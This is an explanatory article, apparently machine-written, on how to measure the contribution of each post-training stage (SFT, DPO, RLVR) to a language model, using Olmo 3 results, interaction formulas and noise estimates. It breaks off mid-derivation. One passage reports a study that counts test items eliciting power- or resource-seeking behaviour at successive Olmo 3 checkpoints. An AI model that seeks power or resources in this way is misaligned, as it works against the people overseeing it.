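# Interaction effects between post-training stages when measuring each stage's contribution

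## What does it mean to measure one training stage's contribution?

Developers build a large language model in two phases. Pretraining produces a base model by training it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions, work through problems and decline harmful requests. Most developers split post-training into stages, each with its own data and objective, and save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as they go. The checkpoint that a stage trains further is that stage's starting checkpoint.

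Post-training stages cost money, and some damage abilities the model already had. A developer who knows how much each stage contributes can drop any that isn't worth keeping. But each stage trains the model that the earlier stages produced, so the gain from one stage may depend on whether another one ran. This dependence is called an interaction. Where it exists, "the contribution of preference tuning" can mean several things, each with a different value.

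### The usual pipeline

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pipeline in unusual detail. Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its Think variants, which write out their reasoning before answering, go through three post-training stages.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first and trains the model to reproduce example responses. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the objective as minimising −log π(y | x), averaged over the examples, where π(y | x) is the model's probability of producing the example response y given the prompt x. The 7-billion-parameter Think model trained on about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning traces written by other models.

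Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The loss falls as the model widens the log-probability gap between the two, relative to the gap in a frozen reference model, which is normally the checkpoint the stage started from. The Think models were trained on 200,000 pairs. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model generated the chosen responses, and a much weaker 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model generated the rejected ones.

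In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers instead of copying examples. A program checks each answer (whether the result matches or the tests pass), and training raises the expected reward. The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so there is no training signal when all the rewards are the same. Ettinger and colleagues used about 105,000 prompts in maths, code, instruction following and chat, and used a second language model to judge the answers to the chat prompts.

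Some newer pipelines add on-policy distillation (OPD). Like RLVR, OPD trains a student model on its own responses, but a teacher model provides guidance at every token instead of a single reward at the end (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*).

### What the scores measure

Scores for maths and code are usually pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Two models with the same pass@1 can differ in pass@k. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving each problem. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first model's pass@4 is still 50%, while the second's is about 94%. A stage can therefore raise pass@1 by making the model more consistent on problems it already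 solves some of the time, without enabling it to solve any new ones.

Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. For one token it is −Σ p log p, summed over the probabilities p of all possible tokens, and it is zero when the model is certain. When entropy is low, samples are nearly identical, so any later stage that learns from differences between samples has less to learn from.

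A training stage can also reduce a model's capabilities. The alignment tax is capability lost as a side effect of training a model to behave as intended. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as the pretrained model's score on a suite of general tests minus the safety-trained model's score on the same suite. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) also defines it by subtraction, but uses the reference policy as the baseline instead of the pretrained model. If an SFT stage lies between those two baselines, the two definitions can give different taxes for the same pipeline.

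### Three measurements under one name

A stage's conditional gain is the change in score it produces from a specific starting checkpoint. That checkpoint has to be stated because researchers calculate a stage's "contribution" in at least three ways.

The measurement that needs the least compute is checkpoint subtraction, which is the difference between the model's scores before and after the stage. *WaferSAGE* (2026), a study of a small model for analysing defects in silicon wafers, reports scores from a judge model of about 4.0 for the base model, 6.484 after SFT and 6.493 after reinforcement learning. The method credits SFT with about 2.48 points and reinforcement learning with 0.009. These differences correctly describe that run, but they don't show how much reinforcement learning would have added to the base model, which had far more room to improve.

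The contribution calculated by subtraction also depends on which checkpoint is used as the end of a stage. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tracks instrumental convergence, the pursuit of things such as power or resources that are useful for almost any goal, through Olmo 3 checkpoints. Of 76 test items, 19 elicited this safety-relevant behaviour after SFT, 29 after DPO, 35 at step 200 of RLVR and 9 at the end of RLVR. Measured against the DPO count, RLVR appears to add six cases if the endpoint is step 200 and to remove 20 if it is the final checkpoint.

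Removal takes more work. The experimenter leaves the stage out, reruns every later stage, and compares the two finished models. The result is what the finished model would lose if the pipeline skipped the stage, including anything the stage did to help or hinder later stages. A developer deciding whether to keep a stage needs this figure. But rerunning the later stages takes a lot of compute, and there can be more than one way to do it. When preparing the RLVR data for the 7B Think model, Ettinger and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt from the starting checkpoint and discarded the prompts it solved more than 62.5% of the time. Removing DPO changes the starting checkpoint, so the experimenter must either filter again, which changes the data, or keep prompts selected for a different model.

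The remaining method is to apply the stage alone to a common starting model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) does this, training one copy of a base model with reinforcement learning and another with SFT. Reinforcement learning had the smaller effect on general capabilities, and SFT typically lowered them. The comparison is fair because neither method starts from a model the other has changed. For the same reason, a developer cannot use it to predict how reinforcement learning will behave after SFT, where most pipelines put it.

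The common starting model can be an SFT checkpoint instead of the base model. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) always ran SFT first because their models had to learn to answer with an option number before the later stages or the tests could work. The SFT checkpoint is often the natural common starting point for comparing DPO with RLVR.

### The interaction between two stages

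To find out whether two stages interact, an experimenter needs every combination of them. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes this as a full-factorial design, a standard tool of experimental statistics that varies several factors across all their combinations. Two stages that can each be present or absent make four combinations. Writing Y for the score, the interaction of stages A and B is

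I = Y(A and B) − Y(A only) − Y(B only) + Y(neither).

The interaction I is A's gain with B present, Y(A and B) − Y(B only), minus A's gain with B absent, Y(A only) − Y(neither). Swapping A and B doesn't change I.

Here is an invented example. The common starting model scores 40. With stage A only it scores 50, with stage B only 55, and with A followed by B it scores 60. Then I = 60 − 50 − 55 + 40 = −5. Stage A is worth 10 points without B and 5 points with it. Stage B is worth 15 points without A and 10 with it. The three measurements divide up the same pipeline as follows:

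| Measurement (invented scores) | Credit to A | Credit to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint subtraction, A then B | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Removal and rerun | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Stage applied alone | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The pipeline gained 20 points in total. Subtraction always adds up to the total, because the score of the middle checkpoint cancels out. That makes it look like a proper division of credit, but the sum would come out right whatever the interaction was. What subtraction does is charge the whole −5 to B, because B ran second. The removal figures sum to the total plus I, and the stand-alone figures sum to the total minus I, so all three rows agree only when I is zero. (Other rules exist for sharing the −5, among them the Shapley value, which averages over the possible orders.)

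A positive I means that each stage adds more when the other is present (the combination is superadditive). A negative I means that the two stages together achieve less than the sum of their separate gains. The stages may overlap, for instance by both teaching the model the same answer format, or one may obstruct the other. Acikgoz and colleagues found that a stage that improves the current model can make the next stage less effective. The value of I alone does not distinguish overlap from obstruction.

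Values of I from different papers may not be directly comparable. The sign convention is for scores where higher is better, so the sign flips for a loss or an error rate. The size also depends on convention. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a factorial study that switched five design choices on and off in small language models, reports contrasts at half the scale used here, so a reported contrast of 0.012 corresponds to an I of about 0.024 if higher-order effects are negligible. An interaction in percentage points may also vanish on another scale. Suppose a model scores 80, either of two stages alone brings it to 90, and both together bring it to 95. In points, I is −5. But each stage halves the error rate whether or not the other is there, so the stages do not interact on a logarithmic scale of errors.

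Noise is a more practical worry. An interaction combines four scores, so if their errors are independent and equally large, the interaction's standard deviation is twice that of a single score. Ettinger and colleagues repeated their evaluations and found an average standard deviation of about 1.5 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 0.25 on the maths benchmark MATH. An interaction would then have a standard deviation of about 3 points on GPQA and 0.5 on MATH. These figures cover only repeated testing of finished models, and repeating the training would presumably add more noise.

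The formula also treats "A and B" as one cell, although the stages could run in either order. Liu and colleagues tested whether order matters by training models on survey answers that over-represented one demographic group's opinions, then measuring how far each model exaggerated the imbalance. SFT, then DPO, then GRPO produced the weakest exaggeration of the five paths they compared, but the exaggeration stayed strong when DPO and GRPO were swapped. An interaction between stages is therefore specific to a particular order, and reversing that order may change its value.

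### What released checkpoints leave out

Few outside researchers can afford to train every combination of stages, so many rely on checkpoints that developers publish. For the 32B Think model, Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) lists a base model, an SFT checkpoint, a DPO checkpoint and the final model after RLVR. Each checkpoint adds one stage to the one before, so these releases cover four of the eight possible combinations of the three stages.

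To measure the interaction between DPO and RLVR after SFT, we need four scores, and the training path supplies all but the score of a model that went straight from SFT to RLVR. Ai2's model card gives the other three for IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys precise instructions. The SFT checkpoint scores 83.9, the DPO checkpoint 80.6 and the final model 89.0. By subtraction, DPO lowered the score by 3.3 points and RLVR raised it by 8.4. If m is the missing score, the interaction is I = 89.0 − 80.6 − m + 83.9, or 92.3 − m. The published scores don't determine m, so they can't show whether DPO helped or hurt the final model. If m were 92.3, the interaction would be zero and the final model would be 3.3 points worse than it would have been without DPO. If m were 86.0, the interaction would be +6.3 and DPO would have made the final model 3 points better, even though the score fell during the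 DPO stage.

More checkpoints from the same sequence of stages do not help, because none of them is the missing model. Ai2 has also published Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which applies RLVR directly to the base model. It is useful as a stand-alone experiment, but it does not fill the gap, because its prompt set, simpler prompt templates and shorter limit on response length make its RLVR stage different from the one in the Think pipeline. The label on the 7B Instruct model's "SFT" checkpoint can also mislead. This model answers without a long reasoning trace, but Ettinger and colleagues started its SFT stage from the Think SFT checkpoint. Subtracting the base model's score from the "SFT" checkpoint's score therefore measures the effect of two rounds of SFT.

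Studies that work from released checkpoints vary in how much they claim. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which tests whether chatbots' advice loses sight of the user's goal, calls its comparison of OLMo 2's base, SFT and DPO checkpoints a "stage decomposition", though it presents this as only a partial answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) claims less about the same model family. In 400 trials, the 7B base model failed to recall a pairing given in its prompt 194 times, compared with 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. Most of the drop came after SFT, but Ravulapalli and Chadha call the contrasts observational and say that they do not isolate the effect of any one training objective. RLVR may have reduced the failures by only one because SFT had already removed most of them, and the four checkpoints cannot show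 what RLVR would have done without SFT.

Getting the missing score requires another training run. For this reason, Liu and colleagues compared five paths, and Ettinger and colleagues also ran RLVR directly on the SFT checkpoint of their 7B model.

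## Do the gains from preference tuning and reinforcement learning add up in Olmo 3?

By running RLVR directly on the SFT checkpoint of the 7B Think model, Ettinger and colleagues obtained the score that released checkpoints leave out. They ran RLVR for 1,000 steps from the SFT checkpoint and for 1,000 steps from the DPO checkpoint, then compared all four models on ten benchmarks. The averages nearly add up:

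| Average of ten benchmarks | Without RLVR | With RLVR | Gain from RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 71.9 | +1.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 | +1.4 |
| Gain from DPO | +2.6 | +2.2 | −0.4 |

The interaction is 74.1 − 72.7 − 71.9 + 70.1 = −0.4. If the two separate gains had added up, the full pipeline would have scored 74.5 instead of 74.1.

For a developer who intends to run RLVR anyway, the relevant figure is the +2.2 that DPO adds to the finished model. The full pipeline had the best average of the four, which supports keeping DPO in this recipe. No model in the comparison ran RLVR before DPO, so the results can't show that running DPO first is better. They also can't show whether the model without DPO would have caught up with more RLVR steps. It might have, because when Ettinger and colleagues later extended the 32B model's RLVR from 750 to 2,300 steps, its performance had still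 not levelled off.

Ettinger and colleagues also write that reinforcement learning yields greater improvements after DPO than directly after SFT, but the opposite is true on these averages. RLVR improved the DPO checkpoint by 1.4 points and the SFT checkpoint by 1.8. The run from the DPO checkpoint still finished with a higher score because it started 2.6 points ahead.

### Large interactions behind a small average

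The individual benchmarks are much further from adding up. This table gives DPO's two conditional gains on each, calculated from the published scores:

| Benchmark | DPO's gain without RLVR | DPO's gain with RLVR | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +2.8 | +7.5 | +4.7 |
| BigBenchHard (23 varied reasoning tasks) | −0.4 | +3.6 | +4.0 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | −2.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
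| MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| AGI Eval (exam questions) | +1.9 | +1.6 | −0.3 |
| HumanEvalPlus (short programs) | +3.2 | +2.0 | −1.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | +5.0 | +3.2 | −1.8 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | +2.7 | −0.2 | −2.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | +5.1 | +1.8 | −3.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | +7.3 | +2.7 | −4.6 |

On BigBenchHard, the SFT checkpoint scored 84.1. DPO alone lowered the score to 83.7 and RLVR alone to 83.2, but using both raised it to 86.8. Testing each stage only on its own would have made both look unhelpful for this benchmark.

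On LiveCodeBench, by contrast, DPO and RLVR together added less than the sum of their separate gains. The SFT checkpoint scored 67.8, DPO alone brought it to 75.1, and RLVR alone brought it to 70.7. Adding the two gains predicts 78.0, but the full pipeline scored 73.4. RLVR therefore raised the score by 2.9 points without DPO but lowered it by 1.7 points with DPO. The shortfall was smaller on AIME 2025, where either stage alone added about five points and both together added 6.6.

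These effects nearly cancel out in the average score. An interaction is calculated by adding and subtracting scores, so the interaction for the average score equals the average of the ten benchmarks' interactions. The four positive interactions add up to 10.8 points and the six negative ones to −14.1, which leaves −3.3, or −0.33 per benchmark (the published averages give −0.4 because of rounding). Ignoring the signs, the average interaction is about 2.5 points.

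The near-zero result therefore depends on which benchmarks are in the average and how much each one counts. The average interaction would be +0.1 without LiveCodeBench, or −0.1 if the two years of AIME counted as one test. The average also covers only ten of the 17 benchmarks that Ettinger and colleagues report for the finished 7B model. It is a reasonable guide for someone who values these ten abilities equally, but a developer of a coding assistant would learn more from LiveCodeBench and HumanEvalPlus, where the stages partly cancelled each other's gains.

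Ettinger and colleagues use three benchmarks to illustrate three patterns in the scores during RLVR training. On AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark that RLVR did not improve, the DPO model kept its lead over the SFT model. On Omega, a set of maths problems that RLVR targeted directly, the two models finished about level. On AIME 2025, the SFT model nearly caught up. A shrinking lead means the stages interact negatively, while a constant lead means they don't interact. On BigBenchHard, which fits none of the three patterns, the DPO model started slightly behind and finished well ahead.

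### Each starting checkpoint had its own prompts

The interaction formula assumes that the RLVR stage is the same whether or not DPO came first. In this experiment, the two RLVR stages used different data because Ettinger and colleagues ran their 62.5% difficulty filter separately for each starting checkpoint. The filter removed any prompt that the checkpoint solved in at least six of eight attempts.

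The filter saves compute, because GRPO learns little from prompts that the model nearly always solves. But a better checkpoint solves more prompts, so the filter removes more of them. If the SFT checkpoint solves a prompt half the time and the DPO checkpoint solves it 70% of the time, the filter has about a 14% chance of removing it from the SFT model's data and about a 55% chance of removing it from the DPO model's data, by the binomial distribution. The DPO model would therefore tend to train on harder prompts.

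The comparison Ettinger and colleagues ran suits someone who plans to follow the whole recipe, including the filter. But measuring how the starting checkpoint alone changes the effect of RLVR requires training both models on the same prompts. Otherwise, the interaction mixes the effect of the checkpoint with the effect of the data.

Ettinger and colleagues also trained the SFT model on the prompts that the DPO model's filter had kept, and it performed about as well as it did on the prompts its own filter had kept. They infer that the SFT model learned little from the extra prompts, which the DPO model had already mastered. The filter is therefore unlikely to explain the difference in average score. However, their curves for this check cover only AlpacaEval, Omega and AIME 2025, so the filter could still have affected scores on BigBenchHard or LiveCodeBench.

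The developers might also have tuned the RLVR stage to suit the DPO checkpoint, which would put the model without DPO at a disadvantage. Some evidence against this is that Ettinger and colleagues chose among RLVR datasets by testing them on an intermediate SFT checkpoint before assembling the final mix.

### How much could be evaluation noise?

Ettinger and colleagues say the four-way comparison rests on one evaluation run. If the four scores have independent errors, each with variance σ², the error variance is 2σ² for a conditional gain and 4σ² for the interaction, so the interaction's error has twice the standard deviation of a single score's. If each score's error has a standard deviation of one point, the interaction's is two points, and an interaction of −0.4 could not be distinguished from noise.

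Measurement error is less than a point on most of these benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues evaluated 14 models three times each and averaged the standard deviations, which came to 0.39 points on BigBenchHard, 0.29 on LiveCodeBench, 0.56 on ZebraLogic and 0.88 on IFEval. Doubling these gives the standard deviation of an interaction, which is about 0.8 points on BigBenchHard and 0.6 on LiveCodeBench. The interactions on those two benchmarks, +4.0 and −4.6, are about five and eight times their standard deviations, so repeated testing of the same four models would almost certainly reproduce them. GPQA has the largest positive interaction in the table, +4.7, but its scores are so noisy that this is only 1.6 standard deviations.

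Combining the errors of all ten benchmarks in the same way, and assuming AIME 2025 is as noisy as AIME 2024, gives a standard deviation of about 0.4 points for the averaged interaction. An interaction of −0.4 is therefore compatible with zero or a small positive value. DPO's 2.2-point gain with RLVR is about seven times its own standard deviation.

These calculations may slightly overstate the noise, because the scores for the SFT and DPO checkpoints match, to the decimal, scores that Ettinger and colleagues report elsewhere as means of three runs. If only the two RLVR scores come from single runs, the interaction's variance is 2.67σ² instead of 4σ², and its standard deviation is 1.6σ instead of 2σ.

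Ettinger and colleagues write that "in no situation" does the SFT model improve over the DPO model after reinforcement learning. Taken literally, this is false on two of the ten benchmarks, since the SFT model finished ahead by 63.1 to 62.9 on ZebraLogic and by 82.8 to 82.3 on IFEval. But both gaps are too small to distinguish from noise. Based on the same errors, the difference between two single-run scores has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points on ZebraLogic and 1.2 on IFEval. The scores support the weaker claim that starting from SFT was not clearly better on any of the ten.

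The released 7B Think model offers an informal check. It was also trained with RLVR from the DPO checkpoint on the final data mix, but the comparison fixed RLVR at 1,000 steps, so it is not an exact repeat. If its scores replace those of the full pipeline, the interaction on BigBenchHard barely changes (+3.8), while the interaction on LiveCodeBench shrinks from −4.6 to −2.8 and the one on GPQA falls from +4.7 to +0.7. The average interaction changes sign, from −0.3 to +0.4. Training length may explain some of these changes. I would still give some weight to the BigBenchHard result, less to the exact size of the LiveCodeBench interaction, and none to the sign of the average.

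### Why interactions take so much more data

An experiment large enough to measure a stage's gain is usually far too small to measure an interaction. The statistician Andrew Gelman is known for a rule of thumb about this, which he derives in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

The rule compares an interaction with a main effect, which is the average of a stage's gains with and without the other stage. DPO's main effect in Olmo 3 is (2.6 + 2.2)/2 = 2.4 points. This equals half the sum of the two scores with DPO minus half the sum of the two without it. Each of the four scores contributes σ²/4 to the variance, for a total of σ². The interaction's variance is 4σ², so its standard error is twice that of the main effect.

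Suppose the interaction is half the size of the main effect. Its estimate also has twice the noise, so its signal-to-noise ratio is a quarter of the main effect's. Averaging n independent repetitions divides the standard error by √n, so matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as much data.

The 16 depends on both assumptions. If we instead compare the interaction with a single conditional gain, such as DPO's 2.6 points without RLVR, the gain's variance is already 2σ². The interaction's standard error is then only √2 times larger, and an interaction half the size takes eight times the data. The assumed size matters even more. Gelman chose one half as a sensible default for psychology and medicine, where a treatment tends to work somewhat better in one group than another, but training stages may not behave that way. On LiveCodeBench, DPO's main effect is 5.0 points and the interaction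 is −4.6, so if those are the true values, the interaction takes only about five times as much data as the main effect. For the ten-benchmark average, with a main effect of 2.4 and an interaction of −0.4, it takes 144 times as much.

Small experiments also exaggerate the interactions they detect. Researchers often plan for 80% power, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. This requires a true effect of 2.8 standard errors. An interaction half as large, with twice the standard error, is only 0.7 standard errors from zero. It reaches significance about 10% of the time, and only when noise pushes the estimate well away from zero. Gelman simulated this and found that the significant estimates averaged more than three times the true value. Picking out the most extreme interactions from ten benchmarks has a similar effect. BigBenchHard and LiveCodeBench were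 picked out this way, so their true interactions are probably somewhat smaller than those in the table.

### Questions, answers and training runs

"Sixteen times the data" could mean more benchmark questions, more answers to each question, or more training runs. Each reduces a different kind of error, and only more training runs can show whether a stage would have the same effect if the developer ran it again.

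Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a larger pool of possible questions. If a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is

(Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]/K) / n,

where x is the model's expected score on a question and σᵢ² is the variance of its answers to question i. Var(x) reflects the fact that some questions are harder than others, and sampling more answers does nothing to reduce it. In Miller's example, with difficulty spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and the answer variance averages 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and six cut it by five-ninths, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

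Comparisons can be made more precise with little extra work. When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends taking the difference on each question and computing the standard error from those differences. A question that is hard for both models then adds little noise. The same method works for an interaction, since one can calculate I for each question from the four models' scores and then average. This also avoids the assumption that the four models' errors are independent. Errors from sampling answers are independent across models, but errors from the choice of questions are partly shared, and much of the shared part cancels.

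Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much this helps across more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing, but only by 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over several answers. Once the comparison is paired, answer noise usually exceeds question noise. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, question noise on 500 software-engineering tasks was only about a sixth of answer noise. The four Olmo models are also closely related, so sampling more answers would probably make their comparison much more precise.

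Small mathematics benchmarks show why averaging is necessary. AIME has 30 questions a year, so one question is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-evaluated published reasoning models under different random seeds without retraining them. For a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the standard deviation between runs was 4.8 points on AIME 2024, compared with 0.3 on MATH500, which has 500 questions. An interaction calculated from four scores as noisy as those on AIME would have a standard deviation of almost 10 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation seeds for benchmarks this small. Under that standard, most of the reinforcement learning gains others had reported for this model were not statistically significant.

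Olmo 3's scores vary less, but still too much to measure a small interaction from a few answers. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports scores for the released 7B Think model under three evaluation seeds, with eight answers per question. On AIME 2024 the scores were 71.7, 67.9 and 70.8, a spread of 3.8 points, which is twice the size of the interaction on that benchmark. Ettinger and colleagues average 32 answers per AIME question instead of eight, which should halve the error.

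Two training runs of the same recipe that differ only in their random seed produce different models. This adds variance that Miller's formula leaves out and that more questions or more answers can't reduce. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) gives an example from fine-tuning. Enlarging the training set lowered the score by 0.010 with one training seed, and the confidence interval over test items excluded zero, but the effect disappeared with three fresh seeds.

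For reinforcement learning on mathematics, scores can vary between runs by as much as the effects being measured. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), three GRPO runs on a 7B Qwen model scored 8.4, 7.6 and 8.7 on AIME. With 256 answers per question, very little of that spread comes from sampling answers. The study's modified version of GRPO scored 1.0 point higher than the standard one with one seed, and 0.1 and 0.5 points lower with the other two. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares another variant with GRPO on a 2B model, using five data seeds. The variant scored higher on AIME 2024 with every seed, but the gains ranged from 8.9 to 17.4 points, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. An interaction is the difference between two gains, so if both varied this much independently, its standard deviation would be about 4.6 points.

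Averages over several benchmarks vary less between runs than scores on a single benchmark. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports three repeats of each of two GRPO configurations. The standard deviation on AIME was 2.0 points for the first and 5.1 for the second, while the standard deviation of the average over all four benchmarks was 0.9 and 0.2. The 0.2 is probably low by chance. If the benchmarks had varied independently, the second configuration's average would have had a standard deviation of about 1.6, and three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely.

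The Olmo comparison contains one SFT checkpoint, one DPO run and two RLVR runs. All four models share the SFT checkpoint, so luck in the SFT stage largely cancels out when they are compared, but another SFT checkpoint from the same recipe might show a different interaction. SFT runs can vary a lot. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of one fine-tuning recipe on a 35B model averaged 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The weakest model failed to write the required answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

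That leaves the two RLVR runs as the main source of unmeasured noise. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) gives a rough guide to its size on LiveCodeBench. It repeated reinforcement learning on code with three seeds and found a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7B models on the benchmark's hard problems. If Olmo's runs vary by that much, two of them add a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.4 points to the interaction. Including evaluation noise brings the total to roughly 1.2 to 1.5, so the LiveCodeBench interaction of −4.6 is still three or more standard deviations from zero and is probably real. There is no comparable estimate for BigBenchHard, where the evidence for a real interaction is the low evaluation noise and the similar score of the released model.

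Determining whether the average interaction is positive or negative would take many more runs. If the ten-benchmark average had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across RLVR runs, detecting an interaction of 0.4 points with 80% power would take about 25 runs from each starting checkpoint, even with perfect evaluation and no variation in the DPO stage. The RLVR run for the 7B Think model originally took about 15 days, which Ettinger and colleagues later reduced to six.

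## Why does a stage's gain depend on the model it starts from?

In Olmo 3, RLVR raised the LiveCodeBench score of the model that had skipped DPO and lowered the score of the model that had gone through it. The four scores show an interaction between DPO and RLVR but not its cause, which determines how to respond. Harder prompts may restore RLVR's gain if the model had run out of prompts it could learn from, but the training needs no fix if a percentage scale merely compresses improvements near the top.

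Four mechanisms can make a stage's gain depend on the starting checkpoint. Two are scale and learning signal. The third is that a model generates its own training data in RLVR. The fourth is that the earlier stage may have already taught the same thing or left the model harder to change.

### The scale of the score

Many reinforcement learning methods maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the starting checkpoint. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give the optimum of this objective:

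π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Before rescaling, training then multiplies the probability of every correct answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the wrong ones alone. If the reference model solves a prompt with probability p, its odds of success, p/(1 − p), also grow by a factor of exp(1/β). The logarithm of the odds rises by 1/β wherever the model starts, but the gain in percentage points does not stay constant. For β = 1:

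| Success before | Success after | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.2% | 13.2 | 1 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 1 |
| 90% | 96.1% | 6.1 | 1 |

Measuring gains in percentage points can by itself produce an interaction, even if two stages each add 1 to the log-odds whether or not the other has run. If the starting score is 10%, either stage alone raises it to 23.2% and both together raise it to 45.1%, an interaction of +8.7 points. If the starting score is 50%, either alone raises it to 73.1% and both together raise it to 88.1%, an interaction of −8.1 points. The interaction in log-odds is zero in both cases.

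Researchers in other sciences have often found that an interaction can depend on the scale of measurement. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the general rule that some order-preserving transformation of the scores removes an interaction if and only if no factor's effect changes direction. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* describes a genetic variant whose effect does change direction, increasing a trait in one environment and decreasing it in another. For measurements with a floor and a ceiling, *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends log-odds as the default scale, and reporting results on two or more scales when the right one is uncertain. This advice also applies to benchmark percentages, which have a floor and a ceiling too.

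Converting a benchmark's average score to log-odds is not enough, because the formula applies to one prompt at a time. Suppose a stage adds 1 to the log-odds of solving each prompt. A model that solves every prompt half the time would rise from 50% to 73.1%. A model that solves half the prompts 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time also averages 50%, but it would rise to only 59.6%, which is a gain of 0.39 in the log-odds of the average.

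Averages can even reverse an effect that is constant on every question. In this invented example, DPO adds 2.9 to the log-odds of every question, while RLVR adds 1 on half of the questions and subtracts 1 on the other half:

| Questions | RLVR's effect without DPO | RLVR's effect with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Half that RLVR helps | 50% → 73.1% | 95% → 98.1% |
| Half that RLVR harms | 5% → 1.9% | 50% → 26.9% |
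| Average | 27.5% → 37.5% | 72.5% → 62.5% |

RLVR raises the average score by 10 points without DPO and lowers it by 10 points with DPO, even though the two stages do not interact on any single question when measured in log-odds. So when a stage's effect on an average changes sign, no rescaling of that average can remove the interaction, but analyzing each question separately still might.

Real training also departs from the formula. GRPO usually divides each answer's reward, after subtracting the group mean, by the group's standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the optimum for that version with a KL penalty. After each round, the log-odds exceed the reference model's by

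1/(β√(p(1 − p) + ε)),

where p is the success rate in the previous round and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For β = 1 the shift is about 2 when p is 50% and about 3.3 when p is 10% or 90%, so equal gains in log-odds no longer follow. Where the process settles depends on β and on the starting success rate. It always settles above the start, unless the start is exactly 0 or 1. In Mroueh's experiment with a 0.5B Qwen model on grade-school maths, average success rose from 21% to 37.5%, and the prompts that the model had never solved hardly moved.

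Ettinger and colleagues used neither the KL penalty nor the division by the standard deviation in Olmo 3. Without the penalty, the objective keeps increasing up to a 100% success rate on any prompt the model can sometimes solve, so the end point depends on practical matters such as the number of steps. The formula explains why equal amounts of learning can look unequal in points, but it doesn't predict the outcome of such a run.

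During reinforcement learning, the 7B model in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) went from 94.1 to 95.3 on MATH500 and from 48.4 to 64.8 on AIME 2025. The AIME gain is 14 times the MATH500 gain in points but only about 2.8 times in log-odds. The choice of scale therefore accounts for much of the difference between the two gains, but a sizeable difference remains, some of which may come from averaging over questions.

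An experimenter can test whether scale is the whole explanation by sampling many answers to each question from all four models and calculating the interaction in log-odds for each question. If the interaction disappears, no other mechanism is needed. Questions that a model always or never solves need special care because their log-odds are infinite.

### The learning signal

GRPO learns from differences between the rewards in a group. Suppose the model draws g independent answers to a prompt that it solves with probability p. If a fraction r̄ of them is correct, the variance of the rewards within the group is r̄(1 − r̄). The expected value of r̄ is p, and the expected value of r̄² is p² + p(1 − p)/g. Subtracting one from the other gives the expected variance:

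p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g.

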